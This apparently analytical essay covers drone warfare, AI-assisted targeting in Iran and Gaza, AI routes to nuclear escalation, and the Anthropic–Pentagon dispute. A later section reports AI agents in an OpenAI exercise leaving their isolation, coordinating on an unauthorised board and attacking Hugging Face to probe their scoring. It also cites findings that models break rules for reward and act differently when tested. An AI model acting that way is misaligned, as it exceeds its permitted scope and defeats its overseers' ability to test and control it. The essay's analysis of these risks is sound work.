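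Drone attacks followed, and on 8 May Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Harops, which are Israeli-made loitering munitions, over cities including Lahore and Karachi. India said it had knocked out an air defence system in Lahore. It also said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places the following night, possibly to test Indian air defences and gather intelligence. Each side exaggerated its successes, and few of these claims have independent support.

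On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

Drones may have replaced something worse on 8 and 9 May. They let India keep up the pressure after losing aircraft without putting more pilots in danger, and they let Pakistan hit back without killing many Indians. But they also kept the exchange going when both governments might have stopped. India presented its attack on the air bases as a response to Pakistani attacks that included drones. Missiles were the most dangerous part of the crisis, and India had begun using them before either side sent drones in large numbers. On balance, the drone exchange seems to have filled two days in which the crisis could have either eased or escalated.

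### Drones over NATO states

On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over an ally's territory. Nobody died, and Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Poland requested formal consultations within NATO, and the alliance sent more aircraft to its eastern border. A few days later, Romanian pilots followed another drone but did not fire. That autumn, drones also closed airports in Copenhagen, Oslo and Munich, but nobody has proved who flew them.

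If twenty crewed Russian aircraft had entered Poland, NATO would have faced a much more serious choice. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace later that month, NATO pilots escorted them out without firing. These incidents fit Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing a drone provokes a milder response than losing a crew. But Russia probably would not have risked twenty crews over Poland, so the drones made the incident possible as well as milder.

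In August 2026 a drone carrying explosives targeted Leipzig-Halle airport in Germany, and the authorities defused it. German security officials suspect Russian military intelligence, according to *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability* (Lee, 2026). If the drone had destroyed an airliner, the German government would have been under great pressure to retaliate without being sure who was responsible. Doubt about who sent a drone can calm a crisis by giving leaders an excuse to do nothing, but it can also tempt an attacker to go further next time.

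### Iran's drones in the Gulf

In 2026, Iran used drones in a war with the United States that was already under way. The drones hit American bases, logistics hubs and radar stations across the Middle East, according to The Week, and one strike on a base in Kuwait killed six American service members. Drones also damaged energy infrastructure in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and helped Iran gain partial control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

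American forces and their partners shot down most of the drones, but at great expense. A Patriot or THAAD interceptor costs between $4 million and $12 million, more than 100 times the price of a Shahed, which is about $35,000. The Week reports that the attacks badly depleted American interceptor stocks.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of drones widening a war. They let a much weaker state harm several neighbouring countries and everyone who buys oil. Iran also had ballistic missiles that could reach the same targets, so it could have widened the war without drones, though not for as long or as cheaply. It is doubtful that the drones replaced something worse, because although ballistic missiles carry larger warheads, Iran fired those too.

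The six deaths in Kuwait also show that a drone attack can kill people even though the drone has no crew. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by bombing more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American aircraft, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because it would have killed people. Of these two cases, the United States retaliated with airstrikes only in the one where Americans died, as Lin-Greenberg's results would suggest.

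Using up interceptors may have more serious consequences than any of the strikes. Interceptors that the United States fired in the Gulf are no longer available to defend its bases in Japan or South Korea. A rival that knew how few remained might decide that it was a good time to attack. There is no sign that any government has reasoned this way, but a long war against cheap drones would make such an attack more tempting.

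### Denial at the front, attacks behind it

People who think a drone race is unlikely to end in catastrophe can point to the stalemate in Ukraine, where cheap drones have helped a weaker country hold off a stronger one. Russian advances largely stalled in 2026, the Kyiv Independent reports, and a Ukrainian drone operator told the paper that Russia "achieved literally nothing" in its spring offensive. The Latvian intelligence report also concludes that drones make a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely. At sea, Ukrainian drones have sunk or damaged at least 19 warships, according to The Week, and Russia's Black Sea fleet can do little as a result.

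Stalemate may also have made nuclear use less likely. American officials were most worried about it in autumn 2022, when Russian troops were fleeing the Kharkiv region and were in danger of being trapped at Kherson. At that time, drones caused less than a tenth of the losses, and the front could still move quickly. When the front hardly moves, neither government faces a sudden defeat that only a nuclear weapon might prevent. But the stalemate has also let the war continue for years, with more people killed and more time for an accident.

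The opposing view rests on drone attacks behind the front. Ukrainian drones have hit refineries up to 1,000 miles inside Russia, as well as bombers and a radar. Iranian drones have hit targets in at least four Gulf states, including a base in Kuwait. These attacks cost little and put no crew at risk, so governments have launched many that they otherwise would not have. None led to the use of nuclear weapons, but each gave a nuclear power or its allies a new reason to retaliate.

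Each reading is right about part of the war. Short-range drones have mostly stopped armies from advancing, while long-range drones have mostly let states attack more targets. So far, the effect of short-range drones has probably mattered more for the risk of catastrophe, because long-range strikes have been too weak to threaten any state's survival. That could change if long-range drones become as plentiful as short-range ones.

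### What survival so far can prove

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the attack on its bombers, but this is evidence against only the most alarming predictions. It makes a 1% estimate of the chance of nuclear retaliation about twice as credible, relative to a 50% estimate, as it was before. It hardly favours a 1% estimate over a 5% one, because restraint was likely under both. Yet over twenty such attacks, a 5% chance per attack would mean a 64% chance of nuclear use, compared with 18% at 1% per attack.

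None of the four cases was a war between great powers. Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan do, but they fought for only four days. NATO and Russia did not fire on each other, apart from shooting down a few drones. In each case at least one government had strong reasons to keep the conflict limited and could do so without accepting defeat.

People also chose nearly all the targets. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous weapons on both sides could cause a "flash crash", a sudden escalation as each side's software reacts to the other's, much as trading programs can crash a market. None of these wars has tested whether that would happen. Autonomous weapons, which worry critics most, have so far been too rare to affect the course of a war.

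The conditions that produced a stalemate in Ukraine might also be missing in a war over Taiwan. Ukraine holds its front with thousands of trained crews and a very large number of drones. The United States plans to buy 200,000 drones by 2027, according to The Week, or about as many as Russia makes in twelve days. If China attacked before large numbers of drones and crews were in place in Taiwan, the defenders would have to rely on ships and air bases, which would give an advantage to whoever struck first.

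In such a war each side would have good military reasons to attack the other's airfields, radars and missile launchers at once, and some of these would also serve the other's nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A drone sent to destroy conventionally armed missiles could destroy nuclear-armed ones by mistake, and Chinese leaders might think the United States was trying to disarm them. Russia took five days to carry out what it called its response to the attack on its bombers, but Chinese leaders who feared for their nuclear weapons might believe they had only minutes to respond.

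## AI in targeting, planning and nuclear command

In the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, AI helped staff decide what to attack and in what order, and officers then approved the strikes. By the usual definition, this was a limited military use of AI. A government could give up autonomous weapons and still use AI this way, so the dangers of this use should be counted separately from those of a drone race.

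### From sensor data to a strike order

The American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. The software collects satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other data. In 2024 it drew on 179 sources for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition programs put yellow boxes around possible targets on the user's screen, and analysts check these labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result.

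In late 2024 Palantir added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to the system. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can now ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the company is challenging one of the measures in court. Those restrictions did not cover target lists that a person approves, so both Anthropic and the Pentagon accepted the use of AI to produce them.

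American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That average is within the range of 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026) reports for the period after the first three weeks.

Claims about the labour saved are less consistent. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An executive at Palantir, which sells the system, claimed a much larger saving. According to Rudaw, he said that choosing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. That would cut the labour by a factor of 600 to 1,200, compared with about 100 in the exercises.

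Rudaw also cites a Washington Post figure that Maven can process 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from fewer than 100 before it used any AI. Even on the first day, American forces struck only about a fifth of that number. If the figure is right, such a campaign is now limited by the number of weapons and of people with time to check the list, rather than by the supply of targets.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

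Israel used similar systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender recommends people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham in 2024 that Lavender learned what known militants had in common, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with another militant, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. They said commanders chose the score above which a man became a target, so they could lengthen the list by lowering the threshold.

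At one point Lavender's list had as many as 37,000 names. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could get through the whole list in about five working weeks. The army had examined a sample and found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly listed. A third program alerted the army when a listed man entered his family home, where it was easiest to bomb him.

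The Israeli army denied much of this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is only a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and no outsider has inspected the software, so the error rate and the 20 seconds come only from the officers' accounts. The speed of finding targets is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said publicly that a targeting system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2021, compared with the 50 a year the army used to find there.

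People, not AI, decided how many civilians the army was willing to kill. The officers said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians to get one junior militant. That limit would have been deadly with a list of any length, but an army with 50 names can apply it only 50 times.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reconstructs how the school became a target. It stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the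 site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Staff fed the building into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who also say AI was not at fault, and explains that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site already on file.

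Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since some staff may have trusted the software to catch old errors while others overrode its warnings.

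The same mistake could have happened without AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency and its databases did not show the embassy's new address. In Minab, AI probably contributed mostly by speeding up the work. Drawing up lists of proposed targets used to take hours, but before the attack on Iran much of that work took several minutes, so fewer people had a chance to notice the football pitch.

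Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had also cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether the team would have caught the error. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies, so software can also prevent such mistakes. Outsiders cannot yet check any of this against the official findings. In October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in Congress would force its release.

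### How approval becomes a click

Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting shows AI choosing the school by itself. But a person can approve every strike and still add almost nothing to the decision.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. A reviewer who knows this has good reason to check its recommendations closely, but close attention becomes harder to sustain as the software improves. If 98 of every 100 recommendations are right, careful checking will usually find no errors. People in this position tend to trust the machine, which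 psychologists call automation bias. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, told an Abu Dhabi newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality", according to Klare.

More accurate software can lead to more wrongful strikes if the same staff has to review many more targets. Suppose ten people review 100 targets a day, 5 of the targets are wrong, and careful review catches 4 of those. One wrongful strike a day gets through. The commander then buys software that gets only 3% of its targets wrong and asks the same staff to review 1,000 a day. Now 30 targets are wrong, and if hurried review catches one in five, 24 get through.

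Giving reviewers more time would help only if they looked at something new. An officer who spent an hour on the Minab record would still have read that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. Ten minutes with a recent satellite image might have saved the school. Armies could also test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of harmless bags to test its screeners, and a targeting staff could likewise insert false targets and count how many its officers approve. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London institute RUSI, warns that armed forces risk giving up human consideration for speed as AI tools become normal, and a test like this would show whether that had happened.

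None of this comes near a million deaths. Catastrophe becomes a danger if an army fights a nuclear power in the same way. More than 2,000 of the targets struck in Iran were for command and control. In a war with China, such a list could include sites that also serve nuclear forces. China could misunderstand strikes on those sites, just as it could misunderstand a drone attack on missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Officers might each check their own target properly without anyone considering how the whole list would look to China's leaders.

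### Six routes to nuclear war

The six routes that Maas and colleagues describe run from putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons to using it far away from them.

The most direct of the six is to let AI authorise a launch, or choose the targets once a leader has ordered one. The Soviet Union came closest to this late in the Cold War with a system called Perimeter. Once officers had switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the country's missiles more or less automatically, with only a few people involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. With such a system, a false alarm could start a nuclear war that nobody had ordered. Some American commentators have called for an AI version, but senior American defence officials reject the idea, and Maas and colleagues saw no sign that China was working on it. Giving AI this role is probably the least likely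 of the six, because few leaders want to hand over that decision.

Even if people stay in charge, AI could also speed up a conventional war, forcing leaders to decide sooner and with poorer information. A government that believes its enemy's software can find and destroy its missiles within minutes has a reason to rush, even if no such software exists.

A third possibility is a fault in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid, the computers that hold intelligence or the vehicles that carry warheads. For example, an AI program managing the grid might cut the power to an early-warning radar during a crisis. The officers at the radar would know only that it had stopped working, and might suspect sabotage.

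Forged videos or reports could also persuade leaders that an attack was coming, or make it harder for them to agree to calm a crisis. A third country or a terrorist group might use such forgeries to set two nuclear powers against each other, which strategists call catalytic escalation.

AI can also help an attacker break into nuclear command computers. It is hard to establish quickly who is behind a cyberattack or what they want. An intruder might be targeting a network because it directs conventional forces, but if it also carries nuclear orders, its owner could conclude that someone was trying to block those orders before a nuclear strike. Maas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no evidence of states systematically using AI for cyberattacks, but this is probably now the most outdated part of their account.

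The last and broadest route includes AI making a state doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Submarines are the safest place for these weapons because they are hard to find, but large numbers of cheap naval drones might be able to follow them. That might tempt the state tracking the submarines to strike first, and their owner to fire before losing them. Drones sent only to watch a missile base could have a similar effect, since from the ground they would look like scouts for an attack. Maas and colleagues also include the competition itself in this route, because a state in a hurry may put AI into service before it is safe.

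A drone race matters most to this last route, since tracking submarines takes many drones. If the race makes wars faster, it also leaves leaders less time to decide. The other four dangers require few drones or none, so two states could face all of them even after banning autonomous weapons.

Maas and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of these scenarios is. They rank them above drone swarms because here AI acts on weapons that already exist and can kill millions. A mass drone attack would still have to be prepared, whereas a false warning could trigger the launch of weapons that states built and put within range decades ago. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that smoke from 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20–40% for five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Other scientists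 dispute such models. But if the models are even roughly right, a regional nuclear war would easily meet the requirement that several parts of the world be affected, which is the hardest requirement for drones to meet.

The ranking depends more on how many people a nuclear war would kill than on how much AI adds to its likelihood. That is reasonable, since even a small increase in risk would matter. By the same reasoning, if AI made nuclear war slightly less likely, the benefit would be just as large.

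### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

Warning systems without AI have failed badly. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Software that compared the satellite data with radar and the position of the sun might have dismissed the alarm before it reached him. Better surveillance could also reassure a government that its rival's missiles were still in their silos. A government confident that its forces and communications would survive an attack would have less reason to launch before the first warhead landed.

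The benefit of a more accurate warning system depends on how leaders respond to it. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, and its leaders have a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching because of it. They would start a war by mistake about once in 10,000 years. If AI reduces the false alarms to one every ten years and the leaders remain as sceptical as before, they would do so about once in 100,000 years. But people trust an alarm more when it is seldom wrong. If the chance that the leaders act on a false alarm rises to 1 in 500, they would start an accidental war about once in 5,000 years, which is twice the original risk.

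A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If software can confirm or dismiss a warning in one minute instead of six, a president gains five minutes to think. Commanders in the war in Iran used the time they saved to attack more targets, which is a discouraging precedent. But a president facing a nuclear warning has only one decision to make, while a targeting staff always has another target, so the president is more likely to use the extra minutes to decide well.

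The case for AI is therefore much stronger in nuclear warning than in targeting, as long as AI adds a check rather than replacing one. Even then, no program can learn from records of real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. Maas and colleagues add that a new safety device can sometimes increase the overall risk by making a system more complicated and harder to understand. The language models that recommended nuclear threats in simulated crises would be poorly suited to providing this check.

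### What Biden and Xi agreed

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out only the most direct of the six routes. A president who ordered a launch because an AI program had falsely reported an attack would still have kept to the agreement.

American policy was already broader than this. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its official statement on its nuclear weapons, the US government promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. "Informing" is the more useful word because it covers the warnings and analysis that reach the president. China did not agree to that part of the commitment.

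Congress followed in December 2024 with a clause in the annual defence act stating, as US policy, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the way forces confirm that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The clause stays in force under later presidents unless Congress changes it. The Lima agreement was only a statement by two leaders, one of whom left office two months later, and the two countries have not turned it into a treaty.

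Neither text gives the other country a way to check compliance. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what software is running in a bunker. Verification matters less here than it would for drones, because a state that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons protects itself from an accidental war whatever its rival does, and so has little reason to cheat. This also helps explain why the agreement was possible. It is harder to extend to early warning and intelligence because both governments expect AI to give them an advantage there.

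### Target lists and repair schedules

Much of what armed forces do with AI is far less dangerous than these uses. Maas and colleagues quote Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, who expected most military uses of algorithms to be in areas such as logistics and training. If a program wrongly predicts that a helicopter's gearbox will last another month, a mechanic may find the fault at the next inspection. At worst, the helicopter crashes and its crew die, but the mistake doesn't direct a weapon at anyone or give a rival government a reason to respond.

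Some logistics software is riskier than software for repairing helicopters. Scheduling the transport of nuclear warheads is riskier because of the weapons involved. Software could also move an army's fuel and ammunition towards a border so efficiently that neighbouring states mistake the movement for the start of an invasion.

To judge the risk, it is therefore more useful to ask which weapons a system's output can trigger, and whether somebody with independent information has time to correct a mistake, than to count the machines or check that a person approves their output. Ship defence guns fire by themselves, yet they have caused little trouble. A single early-warning program, with a general who approves everything it reports, could do more harm than a million attack drones. A government that cancelled its drones and spent the money on faster target lists and automated nuclear warning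 might therefore leave the world in more danger.

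## Would a drone race bring reckless deployment of dangerous AI?

The software on most attack drones can track a target such as a truck on video but do little else. The most serious fear about a drone race is that armies will rush to put much more capable AI in charge of their weapons before anyone knows how to control it.

This fear depends on four steps. First, rivalry leads armies to test their weapons less. They then remove human checks because people are slow. Next, they give more capable AI command of large numbers of weapons. Finally, one of these systems acts against its operators' intentions and has the means to do great harm. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. At 80% a step, it would be 41%. Nobody has good figures for any of the steps, but there is some evidence about each.

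### Less testing

Anthony Aguirre argues for the first step in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay that also gives the view of the Future of Life Institute. He writes that arms races are easy to lose and hard to win, because a state loses if it fails to compete or if the competition makes both sides less safe. A government that thinks coming second would be a disaster tends to neglect safety, as the teams do in the race-to-the-precipice model.

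A hurried test is most likely to miss rare faults. If a drone's software fails dangerously once in every 10,000 flights, a trial of 1,000 flights has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. An army would need about 30,000 flights without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000. After 3,000 flights without a failure, it could be 95% sure only that the rate was no higher than one in 1,000. Ukraine's drone forces flew 1.7 million sorties in a year, so a failure every 1,000 flights would mean almost five failures a day.

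Five stray drones a day would kill people, but each carries only a small warhead. A fault that affected every drone at once would be worse. Drones running the same program share its flaws, so a new enemy decoy or weather nobody had tested for could make thousands malfunction at the same time.

Armies don't want weapons that hit their own side, which limits how careless they can be, but they have still gone to war with such weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. So many aircraft were flying that even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody.

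A government at war might take more risks, or it might prefer a slower system that it knows to be reliable, because a failure in battle could be disastrous. Kempkey and colleagues count this as one of the main uncertainties in their argument that wars encourage hasty deployment. They also point out that safety may not always reduce speed or capability, in which case nobody would gain by neglecting it.

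For ordinary drones, the first step is plausible but not very dangerous. An army that flies drones every day soon discovers their common faults, though it may miss a rare fault that all its drones share.

### Fewer human checks

Aguirre thinks armies will accept weapons that they cannot supervise, because a weapon that its commander can predict is easier for the enemy to predict too. A drone that follows a few simple rules is easy to oversee, but the enemy can easily trick it. Letting the drone improvise makes it harder to trick, but then its own operators cannot predict it. Each side also wants its autonomous weapons to react before the other's. Aguirre therefore expects these weapons to respond to one another unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene.

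The wars so far support only part of this. In Ukraine, software took over the last stretch of the flight because jamming cut off the pilot, not because the pilot was too slow. Speed matters more when drones hunt other drones, so people may give up control there first. Mistakes there also usually do the least harm, since an interceptor that attacks the wrong drone destroys only a machine. The exception would be an interceptor that mistook an airliner for a drone.

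The 20-second target reviews in Gaza suggest that a human check can also lose its value while a person is still at the controls. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that "human-in-the-loop" is becoming a meaningless phrase that armies and manufacturers use to reassure the public.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry even more about autonomous weapons that work well. They assume, optimistically, that such weapons would obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Even then, a government that risks few of its own soldiers would face less political backlash for starting a war. Equally matched powers might fight more small wars, which could grow into large ones. A weaker country, unable to hurt the attacker on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination.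 If an attacker using autonomous weapons lost three-quarters fewer soldiers in each war but fought five times as many wars, it would lose more soldiers in total.

This danger doesn't require advanced AI, and it grows as the weapons improve. However, military deaths restrain some governments more than others. Russia, for example, has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want rules that require a significant human presence on the battlefield, partly so that a country that starts a war still has to risk its own soldiers' lives. Few elected governments would want to tell voters they had sent soldiers into danger for that reason.

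### What kind of AI would be in command?

The third step of the argument does not hold for most drones. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the Russian Lancet tracks its targets with an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer module. The standard version has 8 gigabytes of memory. A language model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, would need about 500 gigabytes even when heavily compressed. A vision program small enough for the module marks the target in a picture. It may mistake a bus for a tank, but it has no long-term plans and cannot deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer.

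Modules will improve, and drones may soon carry small language models. But designers have to limit a drone's weight and power use, and a drone doesn't need to understand politics to hit a truck. The software that coordinates many drones is more likely to be advanced, because it can run on large computers far from the front.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a preprint on military AI, warns that the "reasoning" of a swarm may be fully alien to people. If so, operators could not supervise the swarm as it acted and would struggle to correct it afterwards. But this depends on the software. A swarm can keep formation and divide up its targets using a few simple rules that engineers understand well. An army would need something like a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) only if it wanted to give 10,000 drones a broad order in plain language and let the software work out the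 rest.

Armed forces have so far used frontier models mainly for planning and intelligence. Kempkey and colleagues' argument about loss of control also concerns these uses, since they define deployment as building AI into military command, logistics and intelligence. They argue that wars outside the great powers could make such deployment more dangerous in three ways. Governments short of time could deploy AI that does not reliably share their aims. A state exhausted by a long war might use AI to replace officials it no longer has, which would give the AI more information, more authority and less supervision. And if the AI misbehaved, outsiders might fail to notice amid the fighting, be unable to tell that AI was responsible, or have no safe way to reach it and shut it down.

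AI systems from different countries could also interact badly even if each worked as intended. These problems are hard to find in advance because each army can test only its own systems.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not try to quantify it. They assume that smaller states and armed groups will obtain highly capable AI. They acknowledge that AI might help a weak government keep better records and that satellite images could make misbehaviour easier to spot. They are also unsure whether these wars would add much pressure beyond the general competition in AI.

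Their argument therefore applies more to the supposedly limited uses of military AI than to drones. An army could let a frontier model run its supply system without owning any autonomous weapons. Drones would matter if that model later gained the authority to launch them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise that did not include Hugging Face. METR, an independent AI evaluator, described the break-in in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they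 were mainly trying to find out how the exercise's scoring program worked.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reports on the attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward, the score that training teaches them to seek. Kempkey and colleagues list the attack as a recent loss-of-control incident, along with one reported by the UK's AI Security Institute.

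Like a drone swarm, the attack involved many copies of the same software exchanging messages to reach a goal. Armies also use scores, such as the points Ukraine awards its drone units. An AI commander trained on a similar score might learn to attack decoys, or anything else the scoring program counted as a tank. If its designers forgot to subtract points for killing civilians, the score would give it no reason to spare them.

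OpenAI also worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI knows its own models far better than most armies would. If weapons had been involved, the victim might have retaliated before the owner knew that its software was responsible.

The incident shows that advanced AI agents can act outside their instructions in large, coordinated groups. But it was a single case and the agents controlled no weapons, so it doesn't establish how often this would happen in an army or how much damage it would do.

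Better testing may not solve the problem. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often recognise when they are in a test and sometimes behave differently as a result. If a vision program passes 30,000 trials, that is good evidence about its next flight in similar conditions, but trials give much weaker evidence about a model that recognises them, however many it passes.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a preprint on detecting loss of control, treats it as a matter of degree. The mildest cases cause harm that people can contain easily, the next are severe and hard to contain, and the worst are permanent. A swarm that attacked the wrong village would probably be among the mildest on this scale, because most small drones need a person to recharge or rearm them after a single flight. A superintelligent system could cause a permanent disaster without drones. Rendall and colleagues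 suggest it might spread copies of itself online, break into critical systems or persuade people to help it. Drones would add most to the danger from a system between these extremes, one that could plan an attack and hide its intentions but not yet control factories and supply lines.

### Anthropic's two conditions

US forces were already using Claude on classified systems when Anthropic tried to write a human check into its Pentagon contract. They used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed by Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* describes how Anthropic, in talks over the $200 million contract, wanted to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to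 use Claude for any lawful purpose, which would have included autonomous weapons, since US policy allows those that pass its reviews.

Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters report. The talks failed in February. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage or infiltration. He used two laws to do so, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

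Anthropic won in California. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the label in March, saying that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns. On 27 August she ruled the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its views. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the court also found the government's case weaker because the government had kept working closely with a company it called a threat.

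An appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version already in military use. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

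The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

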